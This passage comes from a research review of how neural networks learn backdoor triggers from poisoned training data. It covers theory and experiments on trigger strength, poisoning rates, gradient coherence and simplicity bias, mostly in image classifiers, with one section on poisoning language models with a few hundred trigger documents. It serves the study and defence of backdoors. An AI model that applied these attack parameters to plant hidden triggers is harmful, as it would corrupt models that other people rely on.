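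Their theorem also assumes that labels are correct and that every example contains some version of the spurious feature. Extending the recursion to a trigger in a share $p$ of the examples would make $A$ proportional to $p\beta_s^3$. As the attacker poisons fewer examples, the trigger's strength would then have to grow as $p^{-1/3}$ to keep pace with the core feature, compared with $p^{-1/2}$ at low poisoning rates in the linear illustration. If the extension is valid, it is easier for a rare, strong trigger to be learned first under nonlinear learning than under linear learning.

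Spurious features and triggers have different effects on what the network learns next. *Complexity Matters* (2024) analyzes a two-layer network that can predict labels from an easy spurious rule or a harder core rule. Once part of the network has learned the easy rule, most predictions are already right, so the gradient toward the core rule shrinks in the rest of the network. A trigger can't replace the core features, because clean pictures don't contain it. Learning the trigger should even help with clean pictures, because once it accounts for the poisoned dogs' labels, those examples stop training the network to call dogs cats.

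### Orthogonal gradients and the persistence of backdoors

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, offer a theory specific to backdoors, but it assumes the learning order instead of explaining it. They trained a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on poisoned CIFAR-10 data. With the BadNets attack, the attack success rate was 100% after ten epochs, while accuracy on clean test images was 71% and later rose to 94%. Based on runs like this, they assume that the network learns in two stages, first the backdoor and then the clean task. Their theorems explain why learning the clean task does not erase the backdoor.

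The argument approximates the network by a linear function of its parameters. Let $\theta_b$ be the parameters after the backdoor stage and $\theta_c$ the parameters after the clean stage. The output on a poisoned input $x_b$ is then

$$f(x_b;\theta_c) \approx f(x_b;\theta_b) + \nabla f(x_b;\theta_b)\cdot(\theta_c-\theta_b).$$

If clean training moves the parameters at right angles to the gradient on the poisoned input, the last term is zero and the output does not change. Zhang and colleagues call this property orthogonality. They prove an upper limit on the later backdoor loss when the directions are not quite perpendicular, and this limit grows with the overlap between clean and poisoned gradients.

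To test whether the backdoor persists, they trained the network on poisoned data for ten epochs, then on clean data only for 100 more. Clean accuracy rose to 91%, and the attack success rate was still 100%. This is good evidence that learning the clean task need not interfere with an existing backdoor.

However, orthogonality doesn't explain why the backdoor was learned first. In the linear illustration, the average clean and poisoned gradients are exactly perpendicular at the start of training, because they align on pictures of the target class and oppose each other on pictures of the other classes, and these contributions cancel. This holds at every poisoning rate and trigger strength, so the angle is 90° whether the poisoned examples are learned before or after the clean ones.

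The measured angles support the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues count angles of about 70° as orthogonal for deep networks. All 13 of their attacks had a success rate of at least 93% by the tenth epoch, but only one was orthogonal at that point, and seven were orthogonal after 100 epochs. The clearest case is the Composite attack, which uses a combination of ordinary image features as its trigger. Its angle was about 40° after ten epochs, when its success rate was 93%, and 43° after 100, when its success rate was 94%. The network learned this backdoor early and kept it without orthogonal gradients. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives only an upper limit on the damage from overlap.

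The angle also fell, from nearly 80° to about 50°, when the researchers trained a network so that a patch would change its prediction to the target class only for pictures from one source class. The network must use the features of the source class as well as the patch, so the backdoor and the clean task have more in common. The attack still succeeded on 92% to 96% of patched pictures from that class.

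The second property, linearity, is closer to what we mean by a simple trigger. Zhang and colleagues argue that a trigger pushes some neurons so far into their active range that they respond linearly, and that a flat boundary can then separate triggered inputs from others. To test this, they selected the 3% of neurons that contributed most on poisoned inputs, added random noise to the inputs of this subnetwork and measured how well a linear function predicted the changes in its outputs. After ten epochs, BadNets scored 0.99, where 1 is perfectly linear, and an attack that applies an Instagram filter scored 0.60.

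These scores make a linear model of a patch trigger more plausible. They are weaker evidence that simplicity causes early learning, because they come from networks that have already learned the backdoor. Choosing strongly active neurons may also raise the score by itself, since a ReLU neuron is exactly linear whenever it is active. The Instagram attack succeeded on 93% of test pictures by the tenth epoch despite its low score.

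### How strong a trigger the trained model needs

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculate the weakest trigger that reaches a given attack success rate. Their result concerns whether an attack eventually works, not when the network learns it. Their data consist of two bell-shaped clouds of points, one for each class. The attacker takes a fraction $\pi$ of one class, shifts these points by a distance $\alpha$ in a fixed direction and gives them the other label. The classes are equal in size, so the poisoning rate of the whole training set is $\pi/2$.

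They compare a linear classifier with a model that adds one quadratic neuron:

$$f(x) = w\cdot x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u\cdot x)^2 + c.$$

The vector $u$ is the direction the neuron responds to. In the linear model, the poisoned points shift the weights along the trigger direction by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$. A triggered test point lies a distance $\alpha$ along the same direction, so its score shifts by about $\pi\alpha^2$. To keep this shift constant as $\pi$ falls, the attacker must increase $\alpha$ in proportion to $\pi^{-1/2}$.

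The quadratic neuron can become a trigger detector. Poisoning gives $\beta$ a size proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$, and the neuron multiplies this by the square of the trigger's displacement, which gives about $\pi\alpha^4$. The required trigger strength therefore grows only as $\pi^{-1/4}$. With a hundred times fewer poisoned examples, the trigger must be ten times as strong for a linear model but only about 3.2 times as strong for a model that has learned the trigger as a feature.

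Seddik and Seddik checked the exponents on pairs of classes from three image datasets and on artificial data, and the fitted exponents were close to the predicted ones in all four cases. When they distinguished threes from eights in MNIST with $\pi=0.01$ and $\alpha=1$, the attack succeeded on 97% of triggered digits with the quadratic neuron and on 15% without that neuron. The test points were drawn from Gaussian distributions with the same means and variation as the images, rather than from the images themselves. They also found that a neural network free to learn its features could be attacked with a weaker trigger than the same network with nearly fixed features.

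The exponent $-1/2$ also appears in the linear illustration, where the trigger's length must grow as $p^{-1/2}$ for poisoned examples to still be learned faster. It appears in both calculations because the poisoned examples jointly create a weight proportional to their number and to the trigger's length, and this weight is multiplied by the trigger's length again in the output for each poisoned example. But the illustration compares learning speeds at the first step, while Seddik and Seddik solve for the weights that minimize the loss. Their solution involves no training steps, so it doesn't show which examples are learned first.

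The difference is largest for the quadratic neuron, because the theory sets its direction $u$ in advance to match the trigger. When the researchers trained the direction too, at $\pi=0.1$, it reached between 64% and 95% of the best possible overlap with the trigger, which was enough for the quadratic route to dominate. A random starting direction in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, typically has about 2% of that overlap, so the detector would barely exist at the start of training. The theory doesn't predict how soon it forms. Feature learning can therefore explain why a rare trigger eventually works, but it doesn't imply that the network learns the trigger first.

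Seddik and Seddik connect their result to an earlier finding that backdooring a language model takes a nearly constant number of malicious documents, even as the training set grows. Their law explains only part of that finding, because if the training set grows a hundredfold and the number of poisoned examples stays constant, the trigger must still become about 3.2 times as strong.

### When a stronger training trigger weakens the attack

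In the linear illustration, a longer trigger always makes the poisoned loss fall faster at first. However, *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a longer trigger does not always make a better attack if the attacker cannot use the same strength after training. For example, an attacker can make the pattern in the training pictures as strong as they like, but a sticker on a stop sign has a limited size.

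They trained a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-10 classes with a poisoning rate of 5% and a 2×2-pixel trigger in one corner. They varied the trigger's strength in training and kept it fixed in testing. As the training trigger got stronger, the attack success rate rose and then fell, while accuracy on clean pictures kept rising.

Their theory explains this for linear classifiers with many input dimensions. Suppose a classifier needs a score of 5 to fit the poisoned examples securely. If the training trigger has length 2, the weight along it must be 2.5. If the trigger has length 10, a weight of 0.5 is enough. Once the classifier reaches that score, the loss gradient almost vanishes and the weight stops growing. A test trigger of length 1 then adds 2.5 to the score if the training trigger had length 2, but only 0.5 if it had length 10.

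Very weak training triggers also fail, because they create too little weight in the first place. For squared loss, and a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, the weight along the trigger follows the curve

$$h_v(\alpha) \approx \frac{A\alpha}{B+C\alpha^2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the training strength and $A$, $B$ and $C$ are positive constants that depend on the data, the poisoning rate and the regularization (a penalty on large weights). The curve peaks at $\alpha=\sqrt{B/C}$. Flynn and colleagues prove that a peak also exists for other common losses. The decline depends on the mismatch between training and testing. If the test trigger is as strong as the training trigger, the squared-loss formulas imply that the average score of triggered inputs for the target class keeps rising with $\alpha$.

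Adding poisoned examples can backfire for the same reason. In the squared-loss model, a higher poisoning rate increases the weight along a weak training trigger but decreases it along a sufficiently strong one. In both cases, the higher rate reduces how well the weights match the true difference between the classes.

The trigger's direction also matters. Flynn and colleagues find that an attack works best along the direction in which the data vary least, because the classifier otherwise makes little use of that direction. Seddik and Seddik describe triggers along high-variance directions as needing less strength, but their formula implies the opposite, since the required strength is proportional to the spread of the data along the trigger. The two theories therefore agree mathematically, and both fit the definition of a simple feature as one with little noise relative to its signal.

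Clean accuracy rises with the trigger's strength in training because strongly triggered examples are easy to fit and, once fitted, have little effect on the rest of the classifier. As that strength grows without limit, the classifier approaches the one that training without the poisoned examples would produce, at least with losses that flatten out for well-fitted examples.

These results describe trained models, so they don't establish when a network learns the poisoned examples. They do show that the loss on poisoned examples can fall quickly even when the attack rarely succeeds. Li and colleagues concluded that the loss falls faster for stronger attacks, but they tested triggers at the strength used in training. If the trigger is weaker at test time, the poisoned examples that are easiest to fit may produce a backdoor that seldom works.

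## Measurements of gradients and learning order in real training runs

Researchers have recorded gradients, losses and internal representations while image classifiers train on poisoned data. Early in training, poisoned examples lower one another's loss much more than clean examples do, as the shared-trigger theory predicts. But their gradients can be highly coherent even at poisoning rates where the poisoned examples have little effect on the network. Whether the network learns these examples first depends on how many there are and how strongly it responds to the trigger.

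### How training on one example lowers the loss on another

Guan, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Neural Networks with Neural Networks*, estimated how much a training step on one example lowers the loss on another. For a small step, this influence is roughly the dot product of the two per-example gradients, multiplied by the step size $\eta$:

$$r_{ij} \approx \eta\,\nabla\ell_i(w)\cdot\nabla\ell_j(w).$$

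It is positive if the gradients point in similar directions and negative if they oppose each other. For 250 random pairs of CIFAR-10 pictures, tested with two different networks, the estimates were close to the actual changes in loss.

They then averaged the influence over groups of pairs. Let $r_{bb}$ be the average for two poisoned examples, $r_{cc}$ the average for two clean ones, and $r_{bc}$ the average for one of each. With a poisoning rate of $p$, a step on the whole training set lowers the average poisoned loss by $p\,r_{bb}+(1-p)\,r_{bc}$ and the average clean loss by $(1-p)\,r_{cc}+p\,r_{bc}$. The poisoned examples' lead is the difference:

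$$p\,r_{bb} - (1-p)\,r_{cc} + (1-2p)\,r_{bc}.$$

The term $p\,r_{bb}$ measures how much training on poisoned examples speeds up the learning of other poisoned examples, and $(1-p)\,r_{cc}$ measures the same effect among clean examples. The cross term $(1-2p)\,r_{bc}$ appears because clean examples usually outnumber poisoned ones, so the influence between the groups affects the poisoned examples more. If training on clean dogs interferes with learning poisoned dogs, $r_{bc}$ is negative, which slows the poisoned examples relative to the clean ones. This is partly why random label errors are learned late.

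Guan and colleagues tracked the three terms on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 10%. They used the attacks BadNets, Blend and WaNet, the last of which slightly warps each picture. In the early epochs, $p\,r_{bb}$ was much larger than the other two terms.

At a 10% poisoning rate, $p\,r_{bb}$ exceeds $(1-p)\,r_{cc}$ only if an average poisoned pair has more than nine times the influence of an average clean pair. The clean average is likely to be low because about nine tenths of clean pairs in CIFAR-10 come from different classes, and there is little reason to expect these pairs to help each other. Poisoned examples all have the same label. If clean pairs from different classes contribute nothing, a poisoned pair needs only about 0.9 times the influence of a clean pair from the same class. At this rate the poisoned group is as large as a CIFAR-10 class, so even a moderately strong trigger can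 make $p\,r_{bb}$ the larger term. At a 1% rate, a poisoned pair would need about 9.9 times the within-class influence.

### Similarity inside the network

To find out why poisoned examples help each other, Guan and colleagues split the influence by layer. Their derivation covers a fully connected network with a single output. Let $e_i$ be the derivative of the loss on example $i$ with respect to the output, which plays the part of the prediction error. Let $h_l(x_i)$ be the input that layer $l$ receives for picture $x_i$, and $\delta_l(x_i)$ the sensitivity of the network's output to what that layer computes. Then

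$$r_{ij} \approx \eta\,e_i e_j \sum_l \big(h_l(x_i)\cdot h_l(x_j)\big)\,\big(\delta_l(x_i)\cdot\delta_l(x_j)\big).$$

The product $e_i e_j$ depends on the labels, and is positive when both examples need the output to move the same way and negative when they need it to move in opposite ways. The factor $h_l(x_i)\cdot h_l(x_j)$ measures how similar the two pictures are at layer $l$. A picture of a dog labeled "dog" and one labeled "cat" are similar but need opposite changes, so training on one raises the loss on the other. Two pictures with the same trigger and the same label are similar and need the same change. The effect therefore depends on both the shared label and the shared trigger.

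Guan and colleagues measured the similarity factor, which they call synchronization, at several depths of a convolutional network. Images poisoned with BadNets were much more similar to each other than clean images were, starting in the shallow layers, while with WaNet the difference appeared only in the deep layers. Similarity in a shallow layer tends to carry over to later layers, so it contributes to more terms of the sum. This suggests that a network should learn BadNets poisons sooner than WaNet poisons.

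Their loss rankings agree. After each of the first five epochs, they selected as many of the lowest-loss examples as there were poisoned examples, and counted how many of those selected were poisoned. The table gives the result from the best of the five epochs for five dirty-label attacks. A random selection would catch about 10% of the poisoned examples. GTSRB contains images of traffic signs in 43 classes, and CIFAR-100 contains small images in 100 classes.

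| Attack | Trigger | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Fixed patch | 91% | 91% | 89% |
| Dynamic | Varies from picture to picture | 90% | 86% | 91% |
| Blend | Fixed overlay | 89% | 85% | 73% |
| Refool | Artificial reflection | 86% | 75% | 70% |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 72% | 68% | 67% |

These figures show that most individual poisoned examples were among the easiest in the training set, which the average loss curves of Li and colleagues do not show. Taking the best epoch inflates the figures somewhat. WaNet has the lowest share on all three datasets, although its attack success rate was above 99% on each.

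The Dynamic attack's triggers differ from picture to picture, yet the network learned them about as early as it learned a fixed patch. If the similarity explanation is right, the network should represent the attack's poisoned pictures similarly from an early layer on, but Guan and colleagues plotted no similarity scores for them.

Similarity in the deep layers is also hard to interpret as a cause, because a network that has learned to give all poisoned pictures the same output will tend to represent them alike in its last layers, whatever made it learn the trigger. Similarity in the shallow layers is more informative, since a fixed patch produces similar responses there even before the network has learned which label goes with the patch.

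### Coherent gradients at every poisoning rate

A dot product can be large because two gradients point the same way or because they are long. Wu and colleagues recorded direction and length separately. They trained a variant of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the Blend attack, varying the poisoning rate and the overlay's share $\alpha$ of the mixed picture.

For direction, they used the gradient signal-to-noise ratio. If $g_{ij}$ is the gradient of example $i$ with respect to parameter $j$, the ratio for that parameter is

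$$\frac{\big(\mathrm{mean}_i\, g_{ij}\big)^2}{\mathrm{variance}_i\, g_{ij}}.$$

A high ratio means that most examples in the group would move the parameter the same way. Averaged over all parameters, the ratio was much higher for poisoned than for clean examples at every rate and overlay strength, especially in the early epochs. The gradient norms, or lengths, were also much larger for the poisoned examples in every setting.

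Coherent gradients are not enough to make a model learn poisoned examples first at every poisoning rate, because each training step follows the sum of the gradients over all examples. At a rate of 0.1%, there are 50 poisoned pictures and 49,950 clean ones. For the poisoned group to contribute as much to the sum as the clean group, its average gradient would have to be 999 times as long, compared with nine times at a 10% rate. A random batch of 128 pictures also has only about a 12% chance of containing any poisoned examples. Wu and colleagues conclude that so few examples cannot dominate the updates, however well their gradients agree.

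Their forgetting counts fit this account. They counted a picture as forgotten when the network gave it its assigned label in one epoch but not in the next. The network forgot poisoned pictures less often as the poisoning rate and the overlay strength rose, but it forgot them less often than clean pictures only when both were high enough. At low poisoning rates, then, the poisoned pictures had more coherent gradients than the clean ones, but the network still forgot them more often.

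The coherence measured at the lowest rate, 0.1%, deserves some caution because the average of a few random numbers is usually further from zero than the average of many. Even if 50 gradients had no common direction, this ratio would be about 0.02, compared with about 0.00002 for 49,950 gradients. Unless the calculation corrects for group size, this effect could account for part of the difference at 0.1%. At a 10% rate, with 5,000 poisoned examples, the distortion is a hundred times smaller.

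### Shared label or shared trigger?

Wu and colleagues attribute the coherence to the target label, because every poisoned example pushes the network toward the same class while the clean examples push it toward ten. This difference probably explains part of the measured ratio. It would explain the learning order only if examples all mislabeled as one class were learned early even without a trigger.

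Such systematic label errors can arise by accident, for example if a labeling program writes "cat" whenever it fails to process a picture. The table compares these errors with the other kinds of wrong label in the linear illustration with ten classes. It applies the formula of Guan and colleagues to the first training step, with 5% of the examples affected, a trigger of squared length 4 and class vectors of squared length 1. The values omit the step size.

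| Affected examples | $p\,r_{bb}$ | $-(1-p)\,r_{cc}$ | $(1-2p)\,r_{bc}$ | Lead over clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One target label, one trigger | 0.185 | −0.086 | 0 | 0.099 |
| One target label, no trigger | 0.005 | −0.086 | 0 | −0.081 |
| Random wrong labels | 0.0001 | −0.086 | −0.009 | −0.094 |

Giving all the errors the same label removes the negative cross term and makes the errors slightly more helpful to each other, but they remain far behind the clean examples. Almost all of the poisoned examples' advantage comes from the trigger.

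A shared label would be more useful in a real network than in the illustration, where the classes have nothing in common. All photographs produce partly similar responses in a real network, so it can quickly learn that "cat" is a frequent label and raise its probability for every picture. With 5% of all pictures relabeled, "cat" makes up 14.5% of the labels, and predicting it with that probability lowers the loss on the mislabeled pictures only from 2.30 to 1.93. To lower it further, the network needs something that distinguishes these pictures from clean ones. A shared label could therefore give wrong labels a brief head start, but it can't explain why the poisoned loss is almost zero after two epochs.

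Real training runs also provide evidence that the label is not the main reason backdoor examples are learned early. Wu and colleagues kept the target label the same and the poisoning rate at 10%, and the loss on poisoned examples fell faster when they strengthened the Blend overlay or the SIG wave pattern.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared three backdoor attacks in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*. They poisoned 10% of the pictures in each CIFAR-10 class with BadNets, Blend or WaNet, always with the same target class, and trained a ResNet-18. They then plotted the last hidden layer's representations of the pictures in two dimensions. BadNets and Blend poisons formed their own clusters early in training, while WaNet poisons were mixed in with clean pictures at first and separated only later.

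Since the rate and the target label were the same in these runs, the difference must come from the trigger. The result also matches the layer measurements of Guan and colleagues, who found that WaNet poisons are alike only in the deep layers. With BadNets, the poisoned pictures also stayed apart from the clean pictures of the target class, which had the same label but no patch.

Liu and colleagues did not compare the losses of the two groups, so their maps are only indirect evidence about learning order. Such maps can also exaggerate or hide gaps between clusters. The network was slightly unusual too, because they added random noise to its internal activity to estimate mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

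Those estimates suggest that after a network learns the trigger, it can treat the rest of the picture quite differently depending on the attack. For BadNets, the last hidden layer retained more information about poisoned pictures than about clean ones, and the poisoned cluster later split into smaller ones. Liu and colleagues interpret this as the network learning the patch first and then the original content of the pictures. For Blend, whose overlay covers the whole picture, the layer kept almost no information about individual poisoned pictures by the end.

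### Small patches and image augmentation

Wu and colleagues suspect that image augmentation caused the slow start in the BadNets runs that were exceptions. Augmentation randomly alters the training pictures in every epoch, for example by shifting or cropping them, so a small patch near the edge may be missing from many of the poisoned pictures. Without the patch, a poisoned picture of a dog is just a mislabeled one, and the correctly labeled dog pictures outweigh its effect on the model.

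This explanation is plausible, and it is consistent with the run by Liu and colleagues, who used no augmentation and saw BadNets poisons separate early. But patches can lose their lead without augmentation too. *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports the loss of every example in a run without augmentation on a CIFAR-10 training set containing seven different attacks. The loss on pictures with a four-pixel checkerboard patch followed the clean loss fairly closely, while the loss on pictures with a single altered pixel stayed above it throughout.

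Both of these attacks changed the labels, had a poisoning rate of 1%, and used the same network and training steps. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the trigger better than most, and the weaker trigger was learned more slowly. The low rate may explain why even the larger patch was not learned first, as BadNets poisons were at 10% in Li and colleagues' experiments. Testing the augmentation explanation directly would require training the same network on the same BadNets data with and without cropping.

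Alex and colleagues also trained on each CIFAR-10 attack separately. In every case, the average loss on poisoned examples followed a different path from the loss on clean ones. The network learned some poisoned groups faster than clean examples and others more slowly. With Narcissus, a clean-label attack that adds an optimized pattern to only 25 pictures, the poisoned loss was higher than the clean loss until epoch 10 and lower afterward.

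The attacks worked despite slow starts, so a backdoor does not need an early lead to succeed. In the combined run, pictures with a trigger hidden in their high-frequency detail began with a higher loss than clean pictures but ended with a lower one, and this attack succeeded on 99.98% of test pictures.

Other attacks in the training set can also affect how well a trigger is learned. On GTSRB, the single-pixel attack succeeded on 1% of test pictures when it was alone and on 93% when other attacks were present. Although this result measures final success rather than learning order, it shows that a trigger's learnability depends partly on the whole training set. The combined runs also had sudden jumps in average loss, so their curves are noisier than those from single attacks.

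### The poisoning rate can reverse the order

A higher poisoning rate can reverse the learning order as well as make the poisoned loss fall faster. Alex and colleagues report that, with an overlay of random noise as the trigger on CIFAR-10, poisoned examples were harder to learn than clean ones at low poisoning rates and easier at high rates. The linear illustration predicts this reversal, because a fixed trigger there has a threshold rate above which the poisoned examples are learned first.

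Wu and colleagues selected the 500 CIFAR-10 training images with the lowest loss early in training. The number of poisoned images among them changed most abruptly under the label-consistent attack, the clean-label method of Turner and colleagues, rising from none at a 5% poisoning rate to all 500 at 10%.

This result supports only limited conclusions. The 500 pictures are the lowest 1% of the training set by loss, so which pictures are in that group can change completely even if the average losses move only moderately. Clean-label attacks add another complication because they poison only pictures of the target class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures per class, or 10% of the total. If the poisoning rate refers to the whole training set, as in the other attacks of the benchmark, a 10% rate leaves no clean pictures of the target class.

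Wu and colleagues also measured the two trained networks' accuracy on a sample of clean pictures and found 99% at the 5% rate but 92% at the 10% rate. A network that had never trained on clean pictures of one class out of ten could easily lose that much accuracy, so the reversal may be due to the missing clean target pictures as well as the larger number of triggers.

In the maps of Liu and colleagues, the same attack started slowly. Its poisoned pictures were scattered among the clean clusters early in training and merged into the target class later. One likely reason is that Turner and colleagues distort these pictures to make them look like other classes.

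### Backdoor learning curves

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, varied more of the relevant factors than the other studies, but they define speed differently. They gave the loss on poisoned examples a weight $\beta$ between 0 and 1 and, for each value, looked for the parameters that minimize

$$L(\text{clean examples}) + \beta\,L(\text{poisoned examples}) + \lambda\,\Omega(w).$$

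Here $\Omega$ is a penalty on large parameters and $\lambda$ sets its strength. A backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test pictures against $\beta$. The model learns the backdoor "fast" if the loss is already low at a small $\beta$. The horizontal axis is a weight, not training time, and each point belongs to a different trained model.

The slope at $\beta=0$ is nevertheless related to the influence that Guan and colleagues measured. It equals

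$$-\,g_{\text{test}}\cdot H^{-1} g_{\text{poison}},$$

where $g_{\text{test}}$ is the gradient of the loss on triggered test pictures, $g_{\text{poison}}$ is the gradient of the loss on poisoned training pictures, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective. Both measures compare the gradients of triggered pictures. Guan and colleagues estimate the effect of a single step, while Cinà and colleagues include the matrix $H$ to estimate the effect after the model has settled at its new optimum.

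Researchers tested linear classifiers and a more flexible kernel method on pairs of classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. The loss on triggered pictures fell at smaller weights when the attacker poisoned more examples, doubled the width of the patch or, on Imagenette, made the pattern more visible. These results agree with the loss curves from ordinary training and extend the finding to models without hidden layers.

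The strength of the penalty also had a large effect. With a strong penalty, some classifiers were accurate on clean pictures but rarely responded to the trigger. In the linear classifiers, learning the backdoor also required larger weights. This complicates the claim that a trigger is simpler than the clean task, because judged by weight size, the backdoor can be more complex. A small patch is easy to describe, but it covers few pixels, so a linear classifier needs large weights on those pixels to change its answer.

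Cinà and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet-18 on all ten Imagenette classes, starting from a network already trained on ImageNet, the much larger photograph collection that Imagenette's classes come from. Their slope measure, which has a maximum of 1, was less informative in this experiment. After ten epochs it was 0.9955 at poisoning rates of both 5% and 15%, although the network assigned 42% of triggered test pictures to the attacker's class at the lower rate and 88% at the higher rate. The study's evidence is therefore strongest for the simpler models.

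### Language models

All of the measurements so far come from image classifiers, and Liu and colleagues describe language models as an open question for their method. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tracked the growth of backdoors during language model training, but did not compare the losses on poisoned and clean text. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

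The attack was meant to make the models write gibberish after the trigger. It worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, but failed with 100. Models of different sizes also began to respond to the trigger after a similar fraction of their training.

These results show when a backdoor becomes effective, but not whether the model learns it before ordinary language. Comparing losses would be misleading for this attack because the poisoned text contains random tokens. Unless the model memorizes the documents, the average loss per token on random tokens from a vocabulary of about 200,000 cannot fall below about 12.2, far above the usual loss on ordinary text. The poisoned text would then have the higher loss even if the backdoor worked perfectly. A fairer test would compare when the model first responds to the trigger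 with when it acquires particular clean skills.

A smaller experiment by Souly and colleagues helps to separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their rate. They continued training a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters so that it would switch from English to German after a trigger. Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. At the lowest rate, reaching the same number of poisoned examples took about 50 times as much clean text as at the highest.

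The learning order could therefore depend on the poisoning rate even if the number of poisoned examples needed is nearly constant. The same number may be enough to create the backdoor, but at a lower rate the model learns more clean text before reaching that number. This experiment can't show whether a new model would learn the backdoor or the clean text first, because this model had already completed half of its original training before the first trigger appeared.

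## Experiments that separate a simple trigger from a shared one

A fixed patch is both simple and shared, so its early learning can't show which property matters. Experiments that change one property more than the other show that a shared pattern is not enough for early learning if the pictures containing it have different labels. They also suggest that the rule linking trigger and label must be fairly simple. It is less certain whether networks learn a complicated trigger late when all its pictures have the same label, because studies of such triggers mostly measure final attack success.

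### What "simple" can mean

A trigger can be simple because it covers few pixels. It can also be simple because it is linearly separable, meaning that a weighted sum of pixel values is enough to tell pictures with the trigger from pictures without it. Or it can be simple because a shallow network of one or two layers can learn it.

A trigger can be simple in one of these senses but not in another. The Blend overlay changes every pixel, but a strong overlay is close to linearly separable because it adds the same pattern to each poisoned image. A single altered pixel is the smallest possible trigger, but in the run by Alex and colleagues, the network learned it more slowly than the clean images.

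*Sometimes less is more* (2026) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, the share of examples in which it agrees with the label, from its availability, how easily a model can extract and use it. Predictivity is easy to calculate, but researchers disagree about how to measure availability. Some proposals count a feature as available if a linear classifier can read it from an untrained network. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, define simplicity bias as reliance on a few directions in the input. A fixed additive trigger is a single direction, so it is simple by this definition no matter how many pixels it covers.

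### Simplicity when all features are equally shared

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which several features predict the label perfectly and differ only in complexity, measured by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes. A linear feature needs one piece, while a "5-slab" feature needs four because the classes alternate across five regions along a line.

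One dataset had 50 features, one linear and 49 of the 5-slab kind. After training, the researchers shuffled each feature's values among the examples to see which features the network used. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the network's performance to chance, while shuffling all of the other 49 had no effect.

They found the same with pictures that stack a handwritten digit on a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class combined the digit 0 with automobiles, and the other combined the digit 1 with trucks. Four standard image classifiers relied only on the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. In another dataset, networks could reach at most 95% accuracy with the linear feature and 100% with the complex features, but they used only the linear one and stayed at about 95%.

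Every example in these datasets contains every feature, so the features are equally shared and only their complexity can explain the preference. This is strong evidence that sharing is not the only factor. However, Shah and colleagues measured which features trained networks rely on, not which ones they learn first. Their simple feature also makes the complex ones unnecessary, whereas a network that learns a trigger still needs other features to classify clean pictures.

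Later studies found the bias to be less absolute. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) shifted a network's preference between the digit and the photograph by changing only its activation function, the nonlinear step inside each layer. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found that networks do respond to the photographs if one considers only their top-ranked spectral components. Depth may matter too, since *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which deeper nonlinear models favored shortcuts more strongly. Whether a trigger is simple therefore depends partly on the network.

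Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the bias as a trade-off between the bits needed to describe a rule and the bits needed to describe the labels it fails to predict. With more data, a complex rule can save more bits than it takes to describe. The same reasoning suggests that a complex backdoor trigger could save as many bits as a simple one if more examples share it. If recording one wrong label separately takes 10 bits and describing the trigger takes 1,000, the trigger rule saves space when more than 100 examples follow it. A rule that takes ten times as many bits to describe needs more than 1,000 examples. This reasoning describes the best model for a given dataset, but not the order in which training finds the model's parts.

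### A shallow branch beside a deep one

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* tests whether a shallow network can learn backdoors before a deeper one does. The researchers added a two-layer shortcut to WRN-16-1, a 16-layer image classifier, connecting the picture directly to the final classifier. They trained both branches together on poisoned CIFAR-10 data for five epochs and averaged their output probabilities.

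Across five attacks, the shortcut had a higher attack success rate than the original branch early in training, but lower accuracy on clean pictures. After one epoch with BadNets, most poisoned pictures formed a tight cluster in the shortcut's internal representation. In the original branch, they were more scattered, often near their true classes.

This is good evidence that a backdoor is easier for a shallow network than ordinary classification. It doesn't separate the effect of a simple trigger from that of a shared one, because the poisoned pictures in each run also shared a trigger or a way of generating one.

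The researchers also compared the gradients of the loss with respect to the two branches' logits, under eight attacks. At random initialization, the gradients had nearly equal lengths, and their cosine similarity was above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. By the sixth epoch, the shortcut's gradient on poisoned pictures was more than 20 times as long as the original branch's with BadNets, and more than 1,000 times as long with some clean-label attacks. On clean pictures, the two gradients stayed about equal in length.

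The loss formula limits what this ratio can show. Let $p_h$ and $p_o$ be the probabilities that the shortcut and the original branch give to a picture's assigned label. If each branch spreads the rest of its probability evenly over the other classes, then

$$\frac{\lVert\nabla_{z_h}L\rVert}{\lVert\nabla_{z_o}L\rVert} = \frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{p_o(1-p_o)}.$$

Before training, both branches give the label a probability of about 0.1, so the ratio starts near 1 for almost any pair of architectures. This rules out unequal initial predictions, but one branch's parameters may still be able to change its predictions faster than the other's.

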